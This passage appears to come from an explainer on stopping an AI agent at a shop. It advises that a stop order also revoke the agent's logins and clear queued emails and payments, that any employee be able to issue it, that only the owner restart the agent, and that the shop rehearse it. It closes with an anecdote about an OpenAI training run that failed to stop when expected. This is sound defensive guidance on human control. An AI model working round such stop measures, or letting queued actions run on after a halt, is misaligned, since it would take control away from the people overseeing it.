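Halting the model may also leave work running elsewhere. If the agent has already handed the full list to the mail system, the emails will keep going out, so the shop's stop order should also cancel the agent's logins and clear any emails and payments still in the queue. Any employee should be able to give the order, because stopping the agent by mistake usually causes only a short delay. Only the owner should be able to restart the agent.

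The shop should rehearse the stop order during a harmless task and measure the time from the first alert to the last action by any connected system. OpenAI expected its training run to stop automatically in September, but didn't discover that it wouldn't until the company needed it to stop.
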